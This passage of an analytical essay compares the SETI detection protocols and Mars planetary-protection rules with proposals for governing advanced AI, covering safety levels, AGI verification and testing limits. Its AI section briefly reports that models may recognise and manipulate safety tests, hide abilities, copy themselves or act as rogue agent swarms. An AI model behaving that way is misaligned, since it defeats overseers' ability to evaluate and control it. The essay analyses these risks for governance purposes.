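| Whom it addresses | "Parties", whom the IAA lists | Signatories, whom the IAA lists | Everyone in the field, without signatures |
| Checking | The discoverer checks, then alerts other parties | More than one facility or organisation | Ideally several facilities and organisations, with different instruments and methods |
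| Before confirmation | No public announcement by the parties | No duty to disclose checks, and no premature disclosure | No duty to disclose checks, but researchers may need to speak to dispel rumours |
| Explaining the odds to the public | Nothing specific | The Rio Scale or an equivalent | Best practices and tools in science communication |
| Whom to tell after confirmation | The public, astronomers, the UN and seven specialist bodies (national authorities hear earlier) | The public, scientists, the UN and the International Astronomical Union | The public, scientists and the UN, with a peer-reviewed report to a longer list of bodies |
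| Protection of researchers | None | None | Researchers may decline to face the media, and employers should look after their safety and careers |
| Data | Permanent storage | Permanent storage | At least two repositories in different places, including the analysis code |
| Replies | None before "appropriate international consultations" | None without the guidance and consent of a body such as the UN | None until consultations through the UN and similar bodies have reached an outcome |

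Experience changed the rule on disclosure more than any other. The 1989 drafters expected parties to stay silent until they had an answer. By 2010, researchers no longer had to reveal that checks were under way, but they were to answer the press honestly. The 2026 text keeps that freedom and adds two provisions that would have helped in recent cases. Researchers may speak up during the analysis to correct rumours, and if a publicised candidate turns out not to be alien, they should say so promptly and clearly. The Declaration covers scientists and their institutions, so a newspaper that deleted its story would still break no rule.

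In a press release, the International Academy of Astronautics said the new protections were a response to harassment, "doxxing" (publishing someone's private details) and media pressure. It also cited deepfakes and automated misinformation. The Declaration never mentions artificial intelligence. It relies on tamper-proof records and on checks by separate organisations, like those that exposed the forgery in 1998.

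Two of the 2026 provisions may conflict. Discoverers should report a confirmed detection "promptly", but the verification report should also pass peer review. The BLC1 papers came out ten months after the leak. The text doesn't forbid a team from announcing first and publishing later, but it doesn't specify which should come first.

The 2010 wording on replies was in one way the strictest, because it required consent and not merely consultation, but it applied only to its signatories. The 2026 text states that "no reply should be sent" by anyone while consultations are pending. This ban has no end date if the consultations never start, and the text does not specify whether it ends if they finish in disagreement.

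### How the committee rewrote it

In 2022 the SETI committee set up a task group of Garrett, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, the space lawyer Leslie Tennen and the communication researcher Carol Oliver. The committee acted partly to keep control. Garrett told Cooper and Hanks that many groups with no background in the search were discussing how to handle a detection, and that SETI researchers did not want outsiders telling them how to do their work.

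Garrett and colleagues report that in spring 2025 they asked committee members to rate each principle in the draft from 1 to 10. About 15% replied, or around 14 people on a committee of just over 90. The task group sorted the comments with help from ChatGPT and wrote a new draft.

In August 2025 it invited comments from more than 350 people, including early-career researchers, about 25 experts in space law and members of a research group at St Andrews that studies what would follow a detection. It received 30 responses, a rate below 9%. Of the 27 people who rated the draft as a whole, more than 70% gave it at least 8 out of 10.

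According to the IAA's press release, the update "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". That figure seems to include everyone who received an invitation. People who disliked the draft may have been more likely to respond, or they may have ignored it, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the field thinks. But the low response suggests that most researchers did not consider the wording urgent.

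The task group also decided against having signatories, unlike in 1989 and 2010. This has an advantage, because Garrett expects the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else, who would never have signed anything. But Garrett also told Cooper and Hanks, "We can't enforce anything," and without signatories nobody has personally promised to follow the rules, so a critic can no longer hold an observatory to its signature.

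The clause on replies caused the most trouble. The October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, and the August 2025 draft offered softer wording for discussion. The September version restored a plain ban on replying before consultations had finished, and the final text kept it. The discoverer's reward, announcing first, changed slightly from "the privilege but not the obligation" in the September draft to "the opportunity" in the final text.

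The drafters left out METI to avoid repeating the quarrel that split the committee in the 2000s. Garrett called the subject "a bit of a hot potato" and remembered scientific arguments turning personal, though he thought most members would oppose sending unsolicited messages. Unidentified objects in the atmosphere were almost as divisive. Most members wanted to exclude them, but Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and some others disagreed. Garrett settled the matter by limiting the text to phenomena above the official edge of space, 100 kilometres up.

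The committee voted in December 2025 and January 2026. In *A new version of the SETI protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report that a very high proportion of voters approved the text, but they don't give the turnout. The IAA's trustees then adopted it. The organisers of the 2026 space congress in Türkiye scheduled a lecture on the text for 6 October, Denning, Garrett and colleagues' *A New Version of the SETI Protocols* (2026).

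The new Declaration leaves the procedure for international consultations to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement", almost the same words as in 1989. The IAA tried to write such an agreement in 1995, and its text has been on file at the United Nations since 2000. The task group lists the procedure as future work.

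## 2018–2026: New limits for Mars missions and plans to return samples

Planetary protection officials had less time to revise their rules than SETI researchers had to rewrite their Declaration, because the missions they dealt with were changing. By 2018 NASA and SpaceX both wanted to send people to Mars. A human body carries tens of trillions of bacteria, so a limit of 300,000 spores per lander makes little sense for a ship with a crew.

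### Reviews and interim rules, 2018–2020

In February 2018 SpaceX put a Tesla car into orbit around the Sun. Nobody had sterilised it, and it had a remote chance of one day hitting Mars, according to Scientific American's *As Space Becomes a Busy Place, NASA Bolsters Its Planet-Contamination Police*. The car had no scientific purpose, so SpaceX had none of the Viking team's reasons to keep it clean.

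In their review of planetary protection, published later that year, the National Academies found gaps in the rules for companies. COSPAR had worked well enough that the State Department had rarely needed to get involved, but the Academies expected sample returns and crewed flights to change that. They advised the department to start seeking international agreement on future Mars missions.

*Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting* (Cowing, 2026) reports that NASA set up an independent board in 2019 in response to the review and to advice from its own advisory council. The planetary scientist Alan Stern chaired the board, which that October recommended less restrictive categories for most of the Moon and parts of Mars. It also suggested dividing Mars into zones, some for the search for life and others for human activity. Zones are attractive because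 a crew needs only a small part of the planet, but they protect science only if wind and dust don't carry microbes across the boundaries.

In July 2020 NASA issued two interim directives, which its head, Jim Bridenstine, announced in a webinar, according to the news site Executive Gov. The first relaxed the rules for most of the Moon. The second, NASA's *Biological Planetary Protection for Human Missions to Mars* (2020), led mainly to a list of questions to research. A later NASA white paper describes what the agency needed: ways to monitor the microbes people bring, equipment to contain leaks and waste, and data on how the Martian environment carries or kills Earth organisms.

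That second directive expired in July 2023. In December 2025, the National Academies' planetary protection committee was still planning to study "human exploration zones", six years after Stern's board had suggested them (*CoPP Meeting December 2025*, 2025). A month later, NASA's planetary protection officer and two colleagues briefed COSPAR's panel in Athens. Their slides, *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026), listed the guidelines for crewed missions as "TBD".

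### The 2026 directive

Benardini and colleagues also argued that the existing rules no longer suited robotic landers with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. To stay under 300,000 spores, such a lander would need to average fewer than 200 per square metre, a third below the density limit for smaller landers. The team wanted NASA to go back to estimating the probability of contamination.

In a directive that Cowing published on 29 September 2026, NASA head Jared Isaacman limited each mission to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the world it visits. Missions "actively searching for evidence of life in target regions" keep their existing requirements. The limit serves as a baseline while the planetary protection officer reviews the rules for every world NASA explores, with recommendations due by December 2026. NASA would work with COSPAR where appropriate, but "without presuming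 commitments or timelines".

Isaacman also wrote that NASA's objective was "to further reduce this threshold", which literally means making the limit stricter. It is hard to know how firm this commitment is, because most of the directive is about replacing procedures that Isaacman considered outdated, and any reduction depends partly on "NASA's goals".

NASA had already begun recruiting outside experts in August for M-FORCE, a team that would re-estimate the chances of microbes escaping from a spacecraft, surviving and growing on Mars. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reprinted the call for applicants, which covered orbiters and landers that don't look for life. In the call, NASA promised a published report. Eight members had met in Cleveland by late October, according to *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize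 Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026). Their findings were to go to Isaacman first, and NASA would release them "once approved".

Isaacman therefore chose the limit before the team had estimated the quantities in the formula. That order is defensible because how much risk to accept is a value judgement, unlike how well microbes grow on Mars. But the estimates may matter more than the limit. The hypothetical lander from the discussion of the 1960s formula could carry 10 million organisms and still meet the new limit under the lower estimate of growth, but only 100,000 under the higher one.

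COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar change on the day Cowing published the directive. Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, reports that the proposal would let a mission use a model to show that it had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars over 50 years. The existing spore limits would remain as an alternative. If operators can choose between the two, having both options can only make compliance easier, since a mission that fails one test can try the other.

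By 5 December 2026 there was no public sign of M-FORCE's report, NASA's recommendations or a decision by COSPAR's Bureau, though NASA still had most of the month left. The Bureau had approved the previous rewrite of the policy 19 days after the panel endorsed it (COSPAR, 2024), whereas the Mars proposal had been pending for more than nine weeks. But that rewrite was mostly editorial, so a longer wait for a substantive change is not surprising.

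### Is it really the original limit?

Isaacman described the directive as a return to the original standard, which he said came simply from the limits of dry-heat sterilisation. The 1960s record only partly supports that account of the standard's origin, because COSPAR's specialists also derived it from the total risk they would accept.

The directive also changes what is being limited. In 1964 COSPAR limited the chance that a lander carried even one living organism. Isaacman's limit applies to the chance of exposing another world to organisms that could survive and multiply there, which is much less likely. If an organism on board had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and growing, a lander that just met the 1964 limit would have had about a 1 in 10 million chance of contaminating Mars.

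COSPAR's later limit on contamination itself was 1 in 1,000 for all missions combined, or an average of 1 in 100,000 per mission. The closest precedent for the new figure is Viking, whose two missions had a combined allowance of 2 in 10,000. But NASA took that allowance out of a fixed American share, which left less for other missions.

Isaacman also wrote that NASA was "at the close of the original 50-year" period of biological exploration. *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, by Doran and Olson-Francis, reports that the original period was 20 years and that COSPAR later adopted a rolling period of 50 years. Fifty years have passed since Viking landed, but the period for a spacecraft launched in 2028 would run until 2078.

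The exploration that the period was meant to protect is also far from finished. Doran and Olson-Francis count more than 60 attempts to reach Mars, of which about 24 got there and only 10 made a successful soft landing. The new limit may still be a good one, but NASA should defend it as a new choice about risk, because the 1960s rules don't provide the precedent that Isaacman claimed.

### Many missions to one planet

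A limit per mission does not cap the total risk. By the formula for the unilateralist's curse, if a hundred missions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the chance that at least one does is just under 1%. That is ten times what COSPAR accepted in 1966 for about the same number of flights. Ten missions at the limit would use up the 1966 allowance, and a thousand would bring the total risk to 9.5%.

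At the pace of the past six decades, a thousand missions would take many centuries, so the total matters little as long as only space agencies fly. Companies that want to settle Mars could reach a thousand missions much sooner. The definition of a mission would then be important, because ten ships that leave together could count as one mission with a 1 in 10,000 limit or as ten missions with that limit each.

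In the 1960s COSPAR divided its overall contamination limit among countries, though the shares were crude. Its 2026 announcement mentions neither an overall limit nor shares. Benardini and colleagues, however, proposed estimating how much robotic missions have already contaminated Mars, and setting an overall limit would require that estimate as a starting point.

The formula also assumes that the missions' risks are independent, but every operator may rely on the same estimate of how well microbes grow on Mars. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this estimate is 1,000 times too low. If it is, each mission at the limit has about a 1 in 10 chance of contaminating the planet, and after 100 missions contamination is almost certain. Taking both possibilities into account, the total risk from 100 missions is about 11% rather than 1%. A careful modeller would include this uncertainty in each mission's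 estimate, which would make the limit much harder to meet.

### The case for modelling the risk

Scientists know far more about Mars than they did when NASA launched Viking, and some of the new work is reassuring. Cowing (2026), in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*, describes a model in which a landing throws 100 living spores 100 metres into the air. The researchers calculated the chance that somebody would later find one of them in a sample of about two square centimetres:

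| Wind speed | Distance from landing | Chance of finding a spore |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | At most about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7 kilometres | At most about 1 in a billion |

The researchers assumed that every spore stayed alive, which exaggerates the risk. But these small chances grow in proportion to the number of spores. If a landing released 10,000, the chance in still air would rise to as much as 1 in 10 near the lander, though at 500 metres in a light wind it would be only 1 in 200,000. The study is good evidence that a robotic lander won't ruin distant samples by scattering spores. It doesn't cover spores that multiply or a base that leaks for years.

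Cost is a relatively weak argument. Writing about the directive, the Israeli science journalist Blizovsky (2026) cites the European Space Agency's estimate that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5% of the cost of the lander mission for its Rosalind Franklin rover, which will look for life. For its Trace Gas Orbiter, the share was under 1%. The American estimates are higher, at 3% to 14%, but even costs of that size would rarely decide whether a mission flies. The better argument is that engineers could spend the money where it reduces the most risk. Benardini and colleagues give the example of a rover's wiring, which may need 25 hours at 150°C to meet the spore limit. With a probability limit, the team might be able to skip the heating by showing that the microbes inside the wiring would never get out.

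Crewed missions may be unable to meet the existing rules. Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms* that people will inevitably bring microbes to Mars. Their organisation, Pioneer Labs, engineers bacteria that could make useful materials there. They propose testing whether such organisms can grow in Martian conditions instead of trying to limit their number.

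Researchers deprived two engineered strains of carbon for 69 days and, in a separate test, gave them very little water for 56 days. Neither strain grew. The 3/*n* rule for missions without an accident also applies to cells. For one strain, it gave upper limits on the chance of growth of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ without carbon and 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ without enough water. Multiplying these limits gives 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴. By this calculation, a mission could spill about 560 cubic metres of dense bacterial culture on Mars and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000.

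### What the models leave uncertain

That result depends on multiplying the two limits, which is valid only if the lack of carbon and the lack of water stop growth independently. Pedersen and colleagues allow for some error, since a 1,000-litre tank would still pass if growth were 560 times more likely than they calculate. But they left out the possibility of very thin films of almost pure water, which Sagan and his colleagues had raised in 1967 against an earlier proposal to relax the rules. The method also works only for organisms that a laboratory can grow and test, which excludes many human gut microbes.

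Una Nattermann, one of the paper's lead scientists, sits on M-FORCE. She is an obvious choice for the team because she has tried to measure growth in Martian conditions. But she also co-founded Pioneer Labs, which wants to send living organisms to Mars and would benefit from a low estimate of growth.

Estimates of where life can grow have also kept changing. Water activity measures how much of the water in a substance is available to organisms, and pure water has a value of 1. COSPAR assumes that nothing from Earth can multiply below 0.5, which allowed a margin below the lowest confirmed record for growth, now 0.585. Doran and Olson-Francis report a 2026 experiment in which microbes in imitation Martian soil accumulated DNA at 0.34 or below. This is consistent with growth but doesn't prove it, and the experimenters noted that enough water and enough warmth never occur together on Mars today.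 Still, a model with a firm limit of 0.5 might already be wrong.

Blizovsky asks how anyone would check such a model. Engineers can test how many spores come off a spacecraft and how quickly sunlight kills them, but not the model's final probability.

The exception for life-seeking missions keeps a rover clean if the rover is looking for life, but other missions may have landed in the same region first under looser rules. If microbes from an earlier lander have only scattered, the dispersal study suggests that the rover should be safe a short distance away. But if they have found somewhere to grow, cleaning the rover won't help.

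An international working group is trying to solve this problem by listing the research that space agencies should finish before people arrive, including studies of features that a crew would change (Cowing, 2026, *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope Prior to the Arrival*). The group presented preliminary findings in November 2026. Its list will help only if governments pay for the missions and crews wait for the results.

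COSPAR's policy still states that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars". Yet Doran and Olson-Francis describe the return to probabilities as an opening for "creative solutions to accommodate crewed missions". These positions can be consistent if the panel changes only how missions show that they are safe. But the spore limits never had a stated probability, so nobody can show that the new limit is as strict as the old one.

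### Containing samples from Mars

The directive and M-FORCE deal mainly with what missions take to Mars. Samples coming back still fall under restricted Earth return, which requires "breaking the chain of contact", so that nothing that has touched Mars reaches Earth unless it is sterile or sealed inside a container that is clean on the outside. A robotic mission can do this with a sample tube, but a crew cannot spend the journey home sealed away from the Martian dust it brings aboard. Benardini and colleagues list an equivalent method for astronauts among the things NASA still has to develop.

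NASA's draft environmental statement relied on a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the highest standard for dangerous pathogens, to contain the samples on Earth. Science 2.0's *So many serious mistakes in NASA's environmental impact statement*, a critical blog post, objects that a European Science Foundation study had lowered the size of particle such a laboratory must contain from 0.2 to 0.05 microns, a sixth of the size NASA used to rate the respirators in Apollo's isolation garments. Level 4 laboratories already handle viruses not much bigger than that, so size alone does not prove the blog's case, but their staff usually know what organism they have and how to kill it.

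It is also unclear who in the US government would decide whether the precautions were good enough. A 1977 presidential directive requires an agency to prepare an environmental impact statement and get approval from the White House science office before an experiment that could seriously harm the environment. The National Academies found in 2018 that this directive was out of date because it left out some agencies that should take part and did not clearly explain how agencies would review a plan. The government had disbanded Apollo's interagency committee decades earlier.

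NASA and the European Space Agency planned to collect the tubes that the Perseverance rover has been filling on Mars. The plan collapsed as its cost rose and its schedule slipped, and in January 2025 NASA announced that it was studying two cheaper ways to land the equipment. The White House budget office then tried to cancel the project. David's *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project* reports the reaction in January 2026 from supporters who still hoped to recover the samples. That October, Cowing wrote that NASA had not yet revealed a plan for doing so.

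The samples became more interesting in September 2025, when scientists described the best evidence yet of possible traces of life on Mars, though chemistry without life might also explain it. The astrobiologist Chad Pozarycki argued that a double standard about contamination was keeping such material out of American laboratories (Robitzski, 2025). Containment adds to the cost of a return mission, but cost and delay across the whole project ended the NASA–ESA plan, so looser rules alone would probably not have saved it.

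### A laboratory on the Moon

In 2026, Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, who studies invasive species at McGill University, proposed sending samples to a laboratory on the Moon first (Gizmodo, *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*). Robots would do all the work there, and nothing could leave until tests confirmed that it was sterile. Moxley and Ricciardi call the probability of a disaster "largely unknowable" and point out that introduced species on Earth have sometimes spread beyond control.

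A leak from a laboratory on the Moon would not reach any ecosystem, whereas a leak from any laboratory on Earth could. But the lunar laboratory would be expensive to build, and much of the science would be lost because sterilisation can destroy the molecules that researchers most want to study. It would also have to run without astronauts to repair it, because they might carry something home. COSPAR's current rule keeps a spacecraft with failed containment away from the Moon as well as the Earth, so the rule would need to change.

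Moxley and Ricciardi also cite a bacterium that developed drug-resistant strains aboard the International Space Station, which is a reason to worry about microbes that evolve inside crewed ships. A laboratory for Martian rocks would not contain microbes that astronauts bring back in their bodies.

### Tianwen-3 and the race to be first

China expects to launch its own sample return mission, Tianwen-3, in late 2028 and to bring material back around 2031. Its space agency has a seat on COSPAR's panel, and it presented the mission at the panel's January 2026 meeting, according to COSPAR. China is therefore taking part in the voluntary system, but presenting a mission does not mean that anyone has inspected it.

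A race to return samples from Mars could push teams to accept weaker safeguards to avoid delays. Good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months, so a team that finds a fault in its containment system shortly before launch may have to choose between accepting the fault and waiting about two years. Apollo's managers faced a similar choice and put the landing first. The first country to return samples would get most of the prestige but would share the harm from a leak with everyone else.

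Scientific ambition partly counteracts this pressure. A country that wants to announce the first evidence of Martian life needs clean samples that foreign scientists will trust. This gives it a strong reason to keep Earth's microbes out of the sample tubes, but less reason to contain any Martian ones. Apollo's laboratory was also better at protecting the lunar rocks than at containing germs.

No public evidence shows that either country has dropped a safeguard for returned samples in order to be first. NASA currently has little chance to do so because it has not announced a sample-return mission. Isaacman gave faster exploration as a reason for changing the outbound rules, but he did not mention China. If another government doubted China's precautions, the Outer Space Treaty would let it ask for consultations but not inspect the laboratory.

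## 2023–2025: Proposals to copy these rules for AI

### An institute to look for machine intelligence

At the end of May 2023, AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar (2023), in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, dismissively compared preparing for this risk to preparing for an alien invasion. Daniel Castro, who also wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, took the comparison seriously and looked at how scientists had prepared for aliens.

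Castro, in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, worried that governments would overreact to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Some people wanted an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, but Castro thought this would treat AI as a weapon and lead to heavy restrictions. Others wanted a panel like the one that reviews climate science, but Castro thought AGI research was too immature for a panel to give clear advice. Castro mainly objected that both bodies would manage a danger before anyone knew whether AGI was possible. Castro argued that an attack by superintelligent aliens was just as "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic", yet it did not paralyse policy on radio or spaceflight.

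Castro proposed a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. It would seek agreement on the signs and levels of AGI, how to test for it, and what researchers should do if they found it. Companies and universities could voluntarily report their results, and whistleblowers could report anyone who hid them. Castro hoped that the United States and China could cooperate at least on this, despite their rivalry. The institute would leave safety research and ordinary product regulation to others.

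In December 2023, Omaar (2023) also proposed SAGI to senators in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. SAGI would only look for AGI and alert the world if somebody developed it. Omaar contrasted it with a proposed safety project that would have its own computing power and access to companies' models.

The lack of access is a serious weakness. Anyone with a suitable dish can check a SETI claim, which is how observers exposed the EQ Pegasi hoax. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, because the model is on the developer's computers. Castro also left open what should follow the announcement, beyond "a new level of risk management". The drafters of the 1989 SETI Declaration had similarly put off their hardest question.

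### Definitions, tests and a protocol

AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik proposed copying more of SETI's method in the last essay of Schneier, Sanders and colleagues' *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025), a feature in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

Begoli and Sadovnik began with definitions. SETI researchers look for narrow-band signals because no known natural source produces them, but AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable sign of AGI. People disagree about which skills count as intelligence, and about whether a "general" system must do everything a human can. Begoli and Sadovnik also wanted researchers to settle whether AGI would have to be conscious.

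They then considered how to test for AGI. Holding a convincing conversation no longer proves much, since chatbots can do it. IQ tests and tests of creative problem-solving, rapid learning and reasoning could provide a first baseline. But a machine might score very high on an IQ test and still fail at simpler tasks, or have abilities that no human test measures. They also called for an internationally recognised protocol that, like the SETI principles, would emphasise checking, openness and cooperation. It would also need to cover how to contain an AGI and whether it had rights.

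Begoli and Sadovnik admitted that the analogy "can go only so far". People would create an AGI, whereas nobody controls whether aliens exist. They also expected AGI to emerge slowly, so that detecting it might take years or decades, while contact with aliens could be sudden. This second difference weakens their proposal more than they suggest, because a protocol that starts with detection needs a clear moment of detection.

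### Castro's premise in late 2026

Castro wrote that existing models were not the ones making people fear for humanity's survival, and that AGI might prove "a perpetual mirage". The first claim was out of date by late 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November the AI developer Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

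METR, an outside evaluator, had reached a similar view of earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after an incident involving swarms of rogue AI agents. Eadicicco reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

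Human extinction from AI remains hypothetical. But Castro argued for waiting because nobody knew whether dangerous systems were possible, and developers now hold back models they have already built. A SAGI Institute could still be useful for setting common tests, but it is no longer a good reason to postpone other rules.

### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic took its model from biology. American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from open benches for harmless microbes to sealed suits and filtered air for the deadliest viruses. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a policy with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on them:

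- ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
- ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
- ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without help. For the second of these, the test was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.
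- Anthropic promised to define tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level had deployment rules, which covered what people do with a model, and containment rules, which covered the dangers of merely having it, such as theft or an escape during internal use. The containment rules are closer to what a biosafety laboratory does.

Anthropic pointed out from the start the main flaw in comparing its levels to biosafety levels. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist, while Anthropic's higher levels covered systems that nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it".

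ASL-3, the level that Anthropic had described in detail, worked fairly well. Anthropic (2026) reports that it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. It had much more trouble telling whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

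In February 2026 Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards level by level for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, uses the levels only as names for safeguards already in use. For later abilities, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its system is safe, because fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid". Anthropic's policy page still listed this version as the newest on 2 December. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the company kept its existing protections but dropped its commitment to pause.

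COSPAR has also moved between arguments and lists. It replaced probabilities with spore counts, and its 2026 proposal for Mars would partly reverse that change. An argument can fit a new situation better than a list can, but somebody has to judge the argument, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

### The expert panel on general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle by contract who would decide that AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would reportedly count as achieved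 only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. An accountant could estimate those profits, but they are a poor measure of whether a system is dangerous.

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The two companies would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify a test for them to apply.

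The panel resembled SETI's rule that others should confirm a discovery, but it existed to protect the companies' financial interests. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to have a neutral party check the claim. But the panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it would not have protected the public if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet.

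The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the AGI definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft did not mention AGI or the panel in its announcement, and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same payment terms. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone. There is no public sign that the panel ever judged a claim.

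The two companies had their own money at stake, and they replaced an event they could not define with a date and a sum of money. Safety rules can partly copy this approach. For example, Anthropic now promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, which it can do without deciding whether anything counts as AGI.

### Where AI differs from aliens and microbes

AI is built rather than found, and this difference matters most in choosing which lesson applies. SETI's rules cover only the response to a signal, because nobody can decide whether a civilisation exists. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test a model and whether they hold it back. This weakens the case for an institute that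 waits for something to appear and strengthens the lesson from planetary protection, where technicians can clean a lander and officials can refuse a launch while the hazard is still on the ground.

Because AI is arriving gradually, it is hard to say when a rule applies. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI progress to run at twice its normal rate. In an example in its policy, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 9², or 81. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a rate of 1.97 times normal, which in the example would mean multiplying by 9^1.97, or about 76. It is hard to believe that anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough for a safeguard to depend on that difference. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking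 that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic has also admitted to investors that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

But because advanced AI is arriving gradually, developers can also try a rule on weaker systems and fix it, as Anthropic did with its safety levels, whereas SETI astronomers have been able to practise only on false alarms.

Profit weakens the lesson from voluntary rules more than anything else. COSPAR's good record comes mostly from government agencies whose scientists wanted Mars kept clean. Axios notes that AI agents become more valuable when they can reach people's email, texts and the internet, though each new permission adds risk. Williams and Freund argue that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold would have brought expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that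 it had crossed one. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid disasters, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This strengthens the case for the FAA's approach to payloads, in which someone other than the operator can refuse permission.

Unlike a star observed through a telescope or a spore sampled with a swab, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic warns in its policy that the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

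Repeating a test may therefore help much less than adding a second observatory does in SETI. If each test catches a dangerous model nine times in ten, three independent tests would all miss it only once in 1,000. But if there is a one in five chance that the model recognises all such tests and behaves well during them, it will pass at least a fifth of the time, however many the developer runs. Testers would need different kinds of evidence, for example from the model's internal workings or from monitoring its ordinary use. Begoli and Sadovnik worried about tests poorly suited to machines, but did not discuss a machine that changes its behaviour to pass them.

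AI governance has a large advantage over SETI and planetary protection because it has plenty of evidence. Nobody has ever studied an alien signal or a Martian microbe, but developers can run a model millions of times. If *n* trials produce no accident, the 3/*n* rule gives a useful upper limit on the risk, as long as future uses resemble past ones. A new model or permission partly resets the count, which favours revising the rules often. Because developers can gather this evidence, guesswork like that in COSPAR's growth estimates is less excusable for AI.

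Evidence about existing models still can't settle what later ones will do. In her testimony, Omaar compared fears about AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer that fear by pointing to cosmic rays, which had hit the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, but AI has no comparable natural record.

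Much of the evidence is also private. The SETI Declaration calls for discoverers to publish their data, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right. Anthropic told METR it was removing information that could speed up other developers, and Zinner notes that METR could not pass on Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Readers therefore know that the company thinks it has met its threshold, but they can't check its reasoning.

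### Mirror bacteria

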